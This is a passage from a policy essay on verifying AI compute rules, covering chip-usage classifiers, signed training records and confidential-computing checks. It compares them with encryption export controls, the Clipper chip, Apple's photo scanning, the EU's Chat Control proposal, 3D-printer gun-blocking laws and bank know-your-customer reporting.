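Frequent checks produce more false alarms. A meter that tested each of the 288 five-minute periods in a day separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would raise nearly three false alarms a day at a single data centre with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by combining evidence from successive periods. Their method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

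The provider can avoid most false alarms by applying a size threshold before it uses the classifier. Suppose that only 1,000 of the million jobs used enough computing to be large training runs, and that these include all 100 real ones. The classifier still catches 99 of the 100 and now wrongly flags only nine of the other 900, so more than nine in ten alarms are correct. The provider looks only at the bill for the remaining 999,000 jobs.

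The nine innocent customers are also better able to defend themselves. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars on computing probably has a lawyer, while a graduate student with a suspended account may not.

### Training records that an inspector can test

Even a classifier that made no mistakes could only report that a customer was training a model. From outside, training a harmful model looks much like training a harmless one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for inspectors to check afterwards how a developer had trained a model. (Chinchilla is a language model that the AI company DeepMind announced in 2022.)

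During training, firmware on each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one weight changes, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to the weights. The chip keeps the hashes in a signed log. The developer keeps a "training transcript", which records how it trained the model, including the data and settings.

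An inspector later picks a sample of chips and reads their logs. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of the training run behind it. A computer that both sides trust then repeats parts of the run to confirm that the transcript leads to weights with that hash. It can also check whether the run followed the rules, such as those on size. The inspector learns the result without the government having to receive the data or the model.

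Sampling makes this practical. Suppose that 1% of a company's chips hold hashes from a training run that it did not declare. An inspector who checks 300 chips at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

A sample of 300 chips works about equally well whether a data centre has 10,000 chips or 100,000, so inspectors don't need to check most of the chips in a large one.

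But the scheme requires a great deal of trust. The inspector has to trust the chips' firmware, and needs a nearly complete list of chips so that nobody can train a large model on unrecorded ones. The developer has to trust that the shared computer will not leak the transcript.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody has yet built a shared computer that rival parties would trust, and that existing ways of proving a transcript is genuine do not scale to the largest models. Randomness in training is another obstacle, because the hashes will not match if an honest repetition gives even slightly different weights.

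It is also difficult to prove what data a model learned from without disclosing the data. In 2023, Choi and colleagues built on Shavit's work and published a protocol for proving what a model was trained on. According to Reuel and colleagues, the protocol requires the developer to give the verifier its training data, weights and code. It also does not work when the developer cannot know all the data in advance, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error.

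The transcript creates its own privacy risk. A company that trained a model on its users' messages would have to keep those messages for as long as an inspector might ask about them, even if it would otherwise have deleted them. The government would not hold the messages, but someone could still steal them, or a court could order the company to hand them over.

### Checks that return only a yes or a no

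With confidential computing, the customer and the regulator might not need a shared computer. They could agree on a checking program, which would run on the customer's model or data in an isolated area of a processor. Attestation would show the regulator that the processor was running the agreed program. In the arrangement Heim and colleagues describe, the customer shares only the result.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a procedure for checking training in this way. The procedure divides the record of a training run into blocks, each covering some of the network's layers over some of the training steps. To check a block, the processor loads the recorded weights into its isolated area and compares their hashes with those on record. It then recomputes the block's outputs from its inputs and repeats the weight update. It returns "PASS" if the results match the record and "FAIL"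 if they don't.

The outputs do not have to match exactly. The check allows a relative error up to a set tolerance:

size of (repeated output − recorded output) ÷ size of recorded output ≤ tolerance

Allowing a tolerance in the check helps with the small numerical differences that can arise when an honest developer repeats a calculation, but somebody has to choose that tolerance. If it is too strict, honest developers will fail the check, and if it is too loose, a false record could pass.

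*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) concerns finished models answering users. Its method relies on the observation that if two models give sufficiently different answers, the values they compute internally must differ too. A proof of this kind could help show that a company was serving the same model that had passed a safety test, but not how the company had trained it.

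The hardware for checking a computer's work without reading its data is already on sale, since the H100 and many other data-centre processors support confidential computing. The other technology needed is less advanced. In 2024, Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could not verify details such as the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code or data. Reuel and colleagues add that the necessary firmware does not exist for current chips, and that the checks could require too much extra computation for the largest models. In April 2026, Ansari placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the twenty mechanisms reviewed.

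A yes-or-no answer about whether a training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP reveals very little, but the same kind of answer could reveal whether the training data includes a particular patient's record. Answers can also be combined, and twenty are enough to distinguish about a million possibilities. The method therefore protects privacy only if the law limits which questions a regulator may ask, and how many.

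| Method | Who holds the records | What the verifier learns | What has to be trustworthy | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing, power and network data | Provider | Maximum compute and probable type of workload | Provider | Providers already collect the data; classifiers work on cooperative users |
| Chip counters | Operator, who passes readings on | Probable type of workload | Counters and the software that reads them | Tested on nine chip models |
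| Separate power sensor | Verifier | Probable type of workload | Sensor and its installation | Tested on one chip, and in simulation for a whole building |
| Signed training records | Chip keeps hashes; developer keeps transcript | Whether the transcript is genuine and the run followed the rules | Firmware, list of chips and shared computer | Proposal |
| Check in isolated hardware | Customer | Pass or fail | Processor, its maker's keys and the checking program | Hardware on sale; checks still in research |

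Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose combining checks from outside and inside a data centre. They write about countries verifying each other's compliance, but the method could also work within one country. A trusted computer would rerun samples of the jobs the data centre had declared, while power meters would help estimate the centre's total computing. If the declared jobs accounted for 97% of the total, inspectors would need to ask only about the other 3%. But power use does not rise in exact proportion to computing, so a small gap might not indicate undeclared jobs.

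Baker and colleagues also propose interviews and whistleblower programmes, which require no new technology, but they do not know how well these would work against people determined to lie.

A flaw in the chip could harm the customer by letting an intruder read data believed to be isolated, or harm the regulator by letting an operator obtain a false "PASS". Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may need replacing. They also consider untrusted suppliers a severe problem, because a government may not trust a foreign manufacturer to leave out hidden backdoors.

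### What is easy to measure and what signals danger

Even if inspectors can reliably check that a developer followed a rule, the rule may not be a good one. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector might prove that a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations, but somebody would still have to show that this limit made the model safer. That becomes harder to show as algorithms grow more efficient, a trend Ansari counts among the main threats to this kind of regulation.

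Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A provider can't tell from a power meter whether a model is being trained on genetic sequences or novels, so it can't tell from the meter whether that threshold applies. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might one day help confirm developers' reports about such data, but this would almost always require some knowledge of the customer's code or data.

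A lower size threshold also brings back many of the false alarms. At the chip prices and efficiency used earlier, a training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $520,000, which a university or a large hospital could afford. If 50,000 of the million jobs passed the lower threshold and the regulator was still looking for the same 100 runs, the same classifier would raise about 500 false alarms and 99 true ones. More of the false alarms would fall on researchers and public institutions. The regulator still would not know which models had learned from biological data.

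A count of chip-hours reveals little about the customer, but it is also a weak sign of danger. Testing whether a model can help someone design a pathogen is much more relevant, but the tester needs access to the model. Reuel and colleagues think that confidential computing could eventually let a verifier run such tests without seeing the weights. This may be the best reason to develop it, because a government could learn about a danger directly without obtaining the model. But a model that shows no dangerous ability in a test may still have one that the testers did not find the right way to bring out.

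### From checking to control

Reuel and colleagues warn that some of these mechanisms "could enable far-reaching control and monitoring of AI chips". They add that governments could use such mechanisms to unreasonably monitor individuals who use the hardware for legitimate purposes.

Research on classifiers gives this concern some support. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier work that used a processor's performance counters to find covert cryptocurrency mining. A government that had access to chip readings for AI safety could train another classifier to look for any lawful activity with a recognisable pattern, and it would not need to install anything new in the data centre.

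Some proposed meters would also control the chip directly. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of small circuits spread across the chip deduct each authorised computation from an allowance. The circuits can also block essential parts of the chip, so the allowance would work much like the expiring licence described earlier. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that widespread use would take another four years.

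The danger depends partly on how the checks are designed. Reuel and colleagues suggest that data should leave the chip only for voluntary verification, with no remote monitoring or control. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Voluntary checks protect customers less if customers must agree to them to get a licence or chips. A law could give firmer protection by listing the information that a chip may report.

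## What happened when governments sought built-in access to encryption and personal devices?

Governments have tried for decades to keep encryption weak enough to break, or to build in a way around it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and promoted a chip that would have given investigators a key to every conversation it protected. The government had given up both policies by about 2000. More recent plans would make phones check their owners' photographs and messages, or make 3D printers check designs for gun parts.

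These cases show what could go wrong if a government required access to the data and code on AI chips, but they are much weaker evidence about rules that only require counting the chips.

### Encryption as a munition

In the early 1990s, US law put encryption in the same category as rocket launchers, as Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. American companies could sell any encryption at home but needed a State Department licence to export a product that contained it. Even offering free encryption software for download required an arms licence. Officials made clear they would not license encryption the government could not break.

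Software companies therefore built weak "export-grade" encryption into their products. Some of it used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. An 80-bit key has a trillion times as many. Browsers and websites also use much longer numbers to set up a secure connection. Attackers break these by solving a mathematical problem instead of trying every value. Export rules limited these numbers to 512 bits, or about 155 decimal digits.

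The export controls hindered the growing internet, which needed encryption for shopping and banking. A National Academy of Sciences study concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The government moved the controls from the State Department to the Commerce Department that year, and in 2000 it loosened them for mass-market and open-source software, according to *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, slides by the cryptographer Nadia Heninger. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) attributes the change partly to industry pressure and looser European rules, and partly to lawsuits in which courts treated code as speech.

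Many websites kept supporting export-grade encryption so that old software could still connect to them. According to *Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, specialists had thought this harmless. Modern browsers asked for strong encryption, and specialists believed that hardly any servers offered the weak kind and that breaking a 512-bit key for every connection would be too much work.

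In March 2015, researchers announced FREAK, an attack that exploits a weak form of encryption called export-grade. The attacker sits between a browser and a website and changes the browser's request to ask for export-grade encryption. The website replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should refuse it, but CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) explains that some software accepted such keys without having asked for them. The attacker then breaks the key and can read the traffic. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) lists Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome among the vulnerable browsers. When the researchers announced the attack, 36.7% of the secure web servers that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade keys.

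A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It affected the Diffie-Hellman method, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection. They first agree openly on a large prime number p and another number g. The browser then chooses a secret number a, and the server a secret number b:

browser sends: g^a mod p

server sends: g^b mod p

both compute the key: g^(ab) mod p

Here "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. An eavesdropper sees both messages but needs a or b to compute the key, and finding either is impractical if p is large enough.

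Breaking export-grade connections that used a 512-bit prime was practical. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) report in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that after a week of preparatory calculations for one prime, they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. The preparation depends only on the prime, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one because it came with a popular server program. The attack worked on 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular. Unlike FREAK, it needed no bug in the browser. The server signed its message, but the signed part did not show whether the connection was export-grade, so the browser could not detect the switch to export-grade encryption.

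The export limits that produced these weaknesses had ended fifteen years earlier. Software makers share the blame, since nobody required them to keep the weak versions after 2000. But they would have had little reason to write those versions without the export rules. By 2015 the weaknesses put Americans at risk as well as the foreigners whose messages the government had wanted to read.

### The Clipper chip

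In 1992, the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls strongly enough to defeat a wiretap. The government worried that criminals would use it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs codes for the US government, hurriedly developed an alternative called the Clipper chip, and officials persuaded AT&T to use it. In return, the government agreed to buy a significant number of the devices, which cost over $1,000 each. The government announced Clipper in April 1993. Companies did not have to use the chip, but products that contained it would be much easier to export than products with other strong encryption.

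Clipper used key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a key in case the authorities need it. Denning and Smid describe the system in detail in *Key Escrowing Today*. Smid managed the programme for the government, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers.

Each chip had a serial number and a permanent secret key, called the unit key. When technicians programmed the chip, a computer split the unit key into two halves, and each half went to a different government agency. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a division of the Treasury. Neither half was any use alone, because the computer combined them with an operation called exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

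unit key = half A XOR half B

for example, 1101 = 1011 XOR 0110

At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a fresh session key to encrypt the conversation. Each chip then sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF:

80 bits (session key, encrypted with the unit key) + 32 bits (serial number) + 16 bits (checksum) = 128 bits

The chip encrypted the whole block again with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it received a valid LEAF.

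An investigator with a wiretap order would record the call and use the family key to open the LEAF, which revealed the chip's serial number. The investigator would send both agencies this number and a certificate of legal authority, and a government lawyer had to confirm that the wiretap was authorised. Once the agencies had supplied their halves of the unit key, a special machine would combine them, recover the session key and decrypt the call. The investigator had to erase the unit key by the end of the authorised period. The designers eventually wanted decryption to begin within two hours of a valid request.

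Critics asked why criminals would use a system that the government had announced it could read, and how the agencies would protect their database of keys. Because the encryption method was secret, critics also had to trust the NSA's assurances about it, although the reviewers, including Denning, found no significant risk of a hidden flaw.

Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a different problem in 1994. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could only check the 16-bit checksum. Because the checksum had only 65,536 possible values, a user could try random LEAFs until the chip accepted one, which would take about 65,536 attempts on average. The false LEAF would let the call or message through but would be useless to an investigator.

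Denning and Smid estimated that the trick took about 42 minutes, which made it impractical for live telephone calls but not for email. AT&T's telephone device also timed out if it did not receive a valid LEAF quickly, and later cards could lock after too many false ones. These are fair replies, but the flaw still defeated the system's purpose because it let users keep the NSA's strong encryption while shutting the government out. It did not let outsiders listen to anyone's calls.

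The *New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway, because its database of keys was such an attractive target and it required an expensive chip when software could encrypt almost for free. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with Clipper. The government proposed other forms of key escrow for several years, then gave up around the time it relaxed the export rules.

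### Apple's plan to check photographs

By the 2010s, popular messaging apps had begun to use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient have the keys. The company that runs the app cannot read the messages, so it cannot search them for images of child sexual abuse the way many online services do. Client-side scanning instead checks files on the user's device before the device encrypts or sends them.

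Apple announced the first detailed plan for a large-scale system in August 2021. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) explains how it would have worked. Each iPhone would carry a list of fingerprints of known child abuse images. The fingerprints were "perceptual hashes", which stay the same or nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image, unlike the hashes used to check training records. To limit any one government's influence, Apple would add an image to the list only if child-protection organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied it.

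The phone would compare this list with the photographs its owner was about to upload to Apple's iCloud storage. Encryption would hide the results from both the phone and Apple until there were thirty matches. Apple's servers could then access low-resolution copies of the matching images and test them with a second, secret kind of fingerprint. An Apple employee would look at any images that still matched before anyone reported the user.

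The threshold protected well against chance errors. Suppose one innocent photograph in a million matched the list by accident. A phone with 10,000 photographs would average 0.01 false matches, so thirty would be practically impossible. But the threshold was much less useful against deliberate attacks. Researchers soon extracted an early version of Apple's fingerprinting program and published tools for making images with matching fingerprints. An attacker could send someone harmless-looking pictures that the phone would flag, and Apple would have to rely on the second fingerprint and the reviewer to clear them.

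Nothing technical prevented Apple from changing the list, lowering the threshold or scanning photographs that were not going to iCloud. Abelson and colleagues pointed out that two allied governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could supply the same fingerprints. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Users could not check what the list contained, because possessing the original images is a crime.

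Apple postponed the launch after researchers published their attacks. It abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to the blog archive linked in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025).

### The engineers' argument

Many of the same security specialists wrote *Keys under doormats* and *Bugs in our Pockets*. They include Blaze and Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of the Diffie-Hellman method. They argue that a backdoor, a built-in way past a product's security, gives one party access but creates a weakness that others can use.

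A key that opens everyone's messages is an attractive target for thieves. Splitting it between agencies, as Clipper did, makes it slow to use, and investigators want fast access, so someone has to keep the key within reach. Key escrow would also undo forward secrecy, in which apps create a new key for each conversation and then delete it so that an attacker who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Escrow requires someone to keep a key that can still open the old messages, so a single theft would expose them all.

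Built-in access also makes software more complicated, and complicated software contains more mistakes. An access function is especially hard to test because investigators use it secretly. Other countries could also demand access. If a British developer had to give the British police access to its app, China could demand the same for its own police.

The best evidence for this argument comes from telephone networks, where many countries already require access for wiretaps. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping function in a Vodafone Greece telephone switch to listen to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. The NSA later tested switches that manufacturers had built to meet government wiretapping requirements and found security problems in every one submitted. In another case, Chinese agents broke into a Google database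 that listed people under surveillance.

Client-side scanning does not need a master key, but Abelson and colleagues think it is worse in some ways because it reaches files that people never send. A scanner compares content with a list and works the same way whether the list contains abuse images or photographs of a protest, so changing the target takes only an update. Governments' demands already extend beyond abuse images. A 2020 resolution on encryption by EU governments also named terrorism and organised crime.

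In 2009 the Chinese government ordered computer makers to include a program called Green Dam on new PCs. The government presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for political terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. The program also had bugs that let any website a user visited take control of the computer.

Green Dam's bugs are a better warning for democratic governments than its political searches, because a government with good intentions could make the same mistakes. The Chinese government seems to have intended the political searches from the start, so they are poor evidence of what a democratic government would do with a scanner.

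### The governments' reply

Police and ministers answer that encryption lets serious crimes go undetected. Denning and Smid described court-approved wiretaps as essential against organised crime, drug trafficking, corruption and terrorism. In 2015, the British prime minister, David Cameron, argued that the country should not allow a means of communication that the state could not read even with a minister's warrant. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said he wanted a "front door", with clear legal rules and court orders, and thought companies could make access safer by planning for it from the start. The same disagreement led to the FBI's dispute with Apple over a locked iPhone in 2016.

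The comparison with telephones has some force, because telephone companies have long had to help investigators carry out wiretaps and most people don't regard that as the end of private life. Abelson and colleagues don't object to lawful wiretaps, but they reply that telephone networks have few operators and fairly uniform equipment, while internet apps come from hundreds of thousands of developers around the world. Even the simpler telephone systems were insecure, as the Greek case showed.

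The police have also overestimated how much encryption would hinder their investigations. An FBI unit warned in 1992 that within three years investigators might understand no more than 40% of their wiretaps, and possibly none. In 2010, ten years after the export rules changed, American investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never prevented them from obtaining the evidence. Blaze explains that investigators can usually find an unencrypted copy on a computer. But these figures are from before the largest messaging apps adopted end-to-end encryption, so they are a weak guide to the present.

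They are also less relevant to child abuse, because a wiretap starts with a suspect, whereas scanning is meant to find people nobody suspects. In 2020 Facebook made over 20 million reports of suspected abuse material, most of which it could not have found by searching only known suspects' accounts. Abelson and colleagues accept that child abuse is a serious problem, but point out that nobody publishes proper figures on how many reports lead to prosecutions. Without those figures, it is hard to say how much protection children would lose.

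The engineers have shown that built-in access creates a security risk that careful design can reduce but not remove. Their findings do not settle whether that risk is always too great. It is greatest when the access covers everyone's private messages, because one failure then affects the whole population.

### Chat Control

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law against online child abuse that critics call "Chat Control". Under the proposal, as Mondaq's *Chat Control* describes it, companies would have to assess the risk that people might use their services to share abuse images or groom children (win their trust to abuse them), and take steps to reduce it. If those steps failed, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a "detection order" requiring the company to scan users' content. An order could last up to 24 months for images and 12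 months for grooming. It had to be targeted and use the least intrusive technology available, and users could appeal.

These safeguards are better than those in Apple's plan because somebody independent would have had to approve the scanning. But the orders could apply to end-to-end encrypted services, which would probably have had to scan on users' devices. Looking for grooming would also mean interpreting text, which is harder than recognising a known image. On a large messaging service, a scanner that wrongly flagged one message in a thousand would produce millions of false alarms a day.

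In November 2023, the European Parliament voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, spent years looking for a compromise, including scanning on the device with the user's consent. In October 2025 Denmark, which was chairing the Council, proposed dropping compulsory detection orders, citing persistent concerns about fundamental rights, cybersecurity and the reliability of scanning technology. The Council agreed a new negotiating position in November without an explicit duty to scan. Critics quoted by Tsai said the position would still pressure companies by treating those that scanned "voluntarily" more favourably.

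EU privacy law would forbid voluntary scanning without a special exception, which legislators introduced in 2021. The exception lapsed on 3 April 2026 after Parliament refused to extend it. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* explains that more than 300 members voted in July against bringing it back, but rejection required 360 votes. Parliament instead added protections for encrypted messages, which the Council accepted.

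The revived exception lasts until 3 April 2028. It lets services such as Gmail and Instagram scan unencrypted messages for abuse, but it does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages or messages that an app is about to encrypt that way. According to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, this rules out client-side scanning, which the old exception had allowed.

The permanent law is still under negotiation. The two sides have provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content from it, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). In June they still disagreed about whether companies may choose to scan everyone or must scan only people under suspicion, as Meister (2026) describes in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. A sixth round of talks at the end of September brought no agreement on private chats,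 Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*.

By late November, Parliament was insisting that a judge approve any scanning and that it be aimed at particular users. The Commission and the Council disagreed, and the Council was apparently considering how to bypass Parliament's negotiators, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). National ambassadors were due to discuss the Council's position on 2 December, and the negotiators planned to meet again on 8 December.

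### Printers that refuse to print guns

A 3D printer builds objects from digital designs. Some people use these printers to make gun parts that the police cannot trace because they have no serial numbers. In 2026, legislators in several US states proposed that printers should check each design and block any that would produce a gun.

California's bill, AB 2047, was the strictest. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* describes the version the state's lower house passed in May. Manufacturers would have had to make a sworn statement that each printer model could block gun designs, and from March 2029 anyone selling a printer without this technology could have faced penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Owners who disabled the check would have committed a crime. Thubron's *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers* adds that the crime required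 intent to make guns, and that it also covered distributing modified printers for that purpose.

Supporters had evidence of a growing problem. According to Thubron, the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety said the number of 3D-printed guns recovered from crimes in 20 cities had risen by nearly 1,000% in five years. But a percentage this large can come from a small starting number, and the figure does not show how many of the guns a printer could have recognised.

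The main technical objection is that gun parts often look like ordinary parts. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, gives the example of a hand drill model, which looks somewhat like a gun. Blocking it would stop innocent people from printing a drill, while allowing it would let people disguise guns as drills. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the technology "censorware". It warned that the bill could prevent owners from installing their own software and encourage manufacturers to check designs in the cloud, which would let a company see what people make at home.

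The legislature passed a much weaker version in September by 30 votes to 10 in the Senate and 60 to 18 in the Assembly, according to Stevenson's *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision* (2026). Governor Newsom signed it on 26 September. According to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must begin checking by July 2027 whether ASTM International, a standards organisation, has published a standard for the blocking technology. If it has, the department must decide whether the standard shows that the technology is feasible, and then has up to two years to publish requirements. The ban on selling other printers begins a year after that.

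If ASTM used all the time available, the ban might not begin until about mid-2032. If it has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never begin. The final law also dropped the compulsory sworn statements and the $25,000 penalties. According to *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026), the law does not apply to printers people already own, and California is the second state with such a law, after New York.

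Colorado chose to regulate what people do with 3D printers. The bill had raised fears that owning a design file could become a crime, but the final law focuses on people who knowingly print working guns or parts. Prosecutors can enforce it without software in printers, but only after someone has made the gun.

California's approach has an advantage over many technology laws because manufacturers have no duty to install the technology until officials find that it is feasible. By contrast, the 2025 text of the Chip Security Act did not require a feasibility study before the first location checks.

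### What carries over to AI chips

The engineers' argument applies to any rule that requires a way to read what an AI chip is processing. If a government required a key that bypassed confidential computing, the same key could expose patients' scans in one data centre and a company's unreleased model in another. Anyone who stole the key would be able to read both. Other governments would have a good reason to ask for a key too, since companies use the same chips worldwide.

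The resemblance is less obvious for hardware checks that return only a yes or a no. Like client-side scanning, these checks examine private data, and an update could change what they check for. But Apple's users could not inspect the list on their phones, whereas the rules for an AI training run don't have to be secret. Attestation can show customers exactly which program is running. This protects them only if they can read the program and refuse updates, and a law that allowed secret checks would remove that protection.

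Chips that need a licence to operate are closer to Clipper, because both depend on a few very valuable keys. A thief with the issuer's signing key could approve smuggled chips, but could not decrypt anyone's data with that key alone. The history of export-grade encryption also suggests that any compulsory function should have an end date and a removal plan. Otherwise the function could stay in the firmware long after the law has changed, when fewer people would be looking for its flaws.

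Counting chips does not require built-in access. A provider can use its billing records to report that a company rented 10,000 chips for a month, without decrypting any files or adding a new way into the machines. A thief who obtained the report might learn something about the company's plans, but could not use it to read the company's data or its users' messages. A basic location check does not read content either, although its code could contain bugs.

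| Requirement | Does it give access to content? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Report chip-hours from the bill | No | None of these cases |
| Answer a location check | No, unless a bug lets an attacker in | Telephone access functions, but only for the risk of bugs |
| Run a checking program on private data | The result may reveal something about it | Client-side scanning |
| Get permission before running a job | It depends on what the chip has to examine | California's 3D-printer law |
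| Provide a key to encrypted processing | Yes | The Clipper chip |

The word "backdoor" therefore does not fit every report on computing. Opponents of the Clipper chip were defending private conversations, and a count of rented chips contains no conversations. Critics of such a count need a different argument, such as the risk to customers named alongside it.

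## What have know-your-customer rules done in banking and gene synthesis?

American banks have reported on their customers to the government for more than fifty years, without giving it access to anyone's computer. Egan and Heim treated banking as the mature model for their compute scheme, so its record is good evidence of what such a duty does in practice. Investigators value the reports, but most of them describe lawful transactions and go unread, and the authorities seem to recover only a tiny share of criminal money. Companies that make DNA to order run narrower checks, which have drawn far fewer privacy complaints.

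### What American banks have to do

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 makes banking less secret. Congress wanted records that would help investigators, and left most of the details to the Treasury. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the duties under the Act have grown.

Under a rule dating from 1972, a bank must file a currency transaction report when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nobody suspects a crime. Casinos and money-transfer businesses now have the same duty. The report gives the name, address and taxpayer number of the person making the transaction, and identifies anyone that person is acting for.

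A shopkeeper with $27,000 in cash could avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. The law calls this structuring, and Congress made it a crime in 1986, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence depends on why the person split the deposits, so people can commit it with money they earned lawfully.

In 1987 the Treasury also told banks to add up a day's cash transactions if they know that the same person made them or benefits from them. This rule affects customers whose transactions are far below the $10,000 limit, because a bank can't tell whether someone who deposits $600 in the morning will return with $9,500 in the afternoon. Some banks told GAO that they record who makes each cash transaction of $500 or more, and others do so for every cash transaction. Three large banks interpret the rule differently and record this only at the $10,000 limit.

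Since the 1990s, banks have also had to file suspicious activity reports, generally on transactions of $5,000 or more that might involve a crime or look as if they were split up to avoid reporting rules. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, because a suspect who knew could move the money or destroy evidence. The secrecy also prevents innocent customers from correcting mistakes.

After the attacks of September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act required banks to verify the identity of anyone opening an account. A later rule extended the checks to people who own or run companies. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* (2026), a bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a corporate customer, and one person who runs it. The bank must verify their identities, but it can usually take the customer's word about who owns the company unless it has reason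 to doubt this.

That is a warning for the November 2026 export rule, under which foreign data centres are expected to find out who ultimately owns or controls their customers. Banks have had years of practice and still rely largely on what customers tell them. They also have less official information to check it against than Congress once intended, because the Trump administration has eliminated most reporting of company ownership to the government (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*).

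### Who uses 28 million reports a year?

The reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025. About 335,000 businesses and other filers submitted more than 28 million reports in total, including smaller categories such as reports on foreign bank accounts. Government agencies searched the data more than 63.9 million times.

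Businesses filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. GAO found from computer logs that law enforcement agencies had opened 5.4% of them through FinCEN's own search system by the end of that period. Older reports had been available for longer, but agencies had opened only 7.6% of those from 2014.

The logs measure use imperfectly. An investigator can read a summary on the results screen without opening the report, or download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them. Some agencies also copy the data into their own systems. When GAO added the available figures from those systems for 2023, it found that agencies had opened less than 3% of the ten-year total that year. These errors could change the percentages somewhat, but it is very unlikely that investigators read most of the reports.

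Investigators nevertheless value cash reports. GAO surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports, and 60% replied. From the replies, it estimated that 96% had used cash reports over three years and 91% considered them important. But it also estimated that 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and that 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keep better records of results than most agencies do. According to FinCEN, 11.7% of the investigations they opened in fiscal year 2025 began with a bank report. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a cash report, although businesses file more than four times as many cash reports as suspicious activity reports. A suspicious activity report was therefore roughly forty times as likely as a cash report to start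 an IRS case. This figure is rough because some cases probably began with reports filed in earlier years.

In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a group that represents large banks, published a survey of 19 institutions. At the median institution, investigators had contacted the bank regarding 4% of its suspicious activity reports. Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so actual use was probably higher.

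It is much harder to measure how much criminal money the system stops. In 2011, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities worldwide seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. It compared known seizures with a total estimated from earlier studies. The estimate is old, the total is very uncertain, and nobody can count the crimes that the rules deterred. But even if the true share were ten times the 0.2% estimate, about 98% of the money would have got through.

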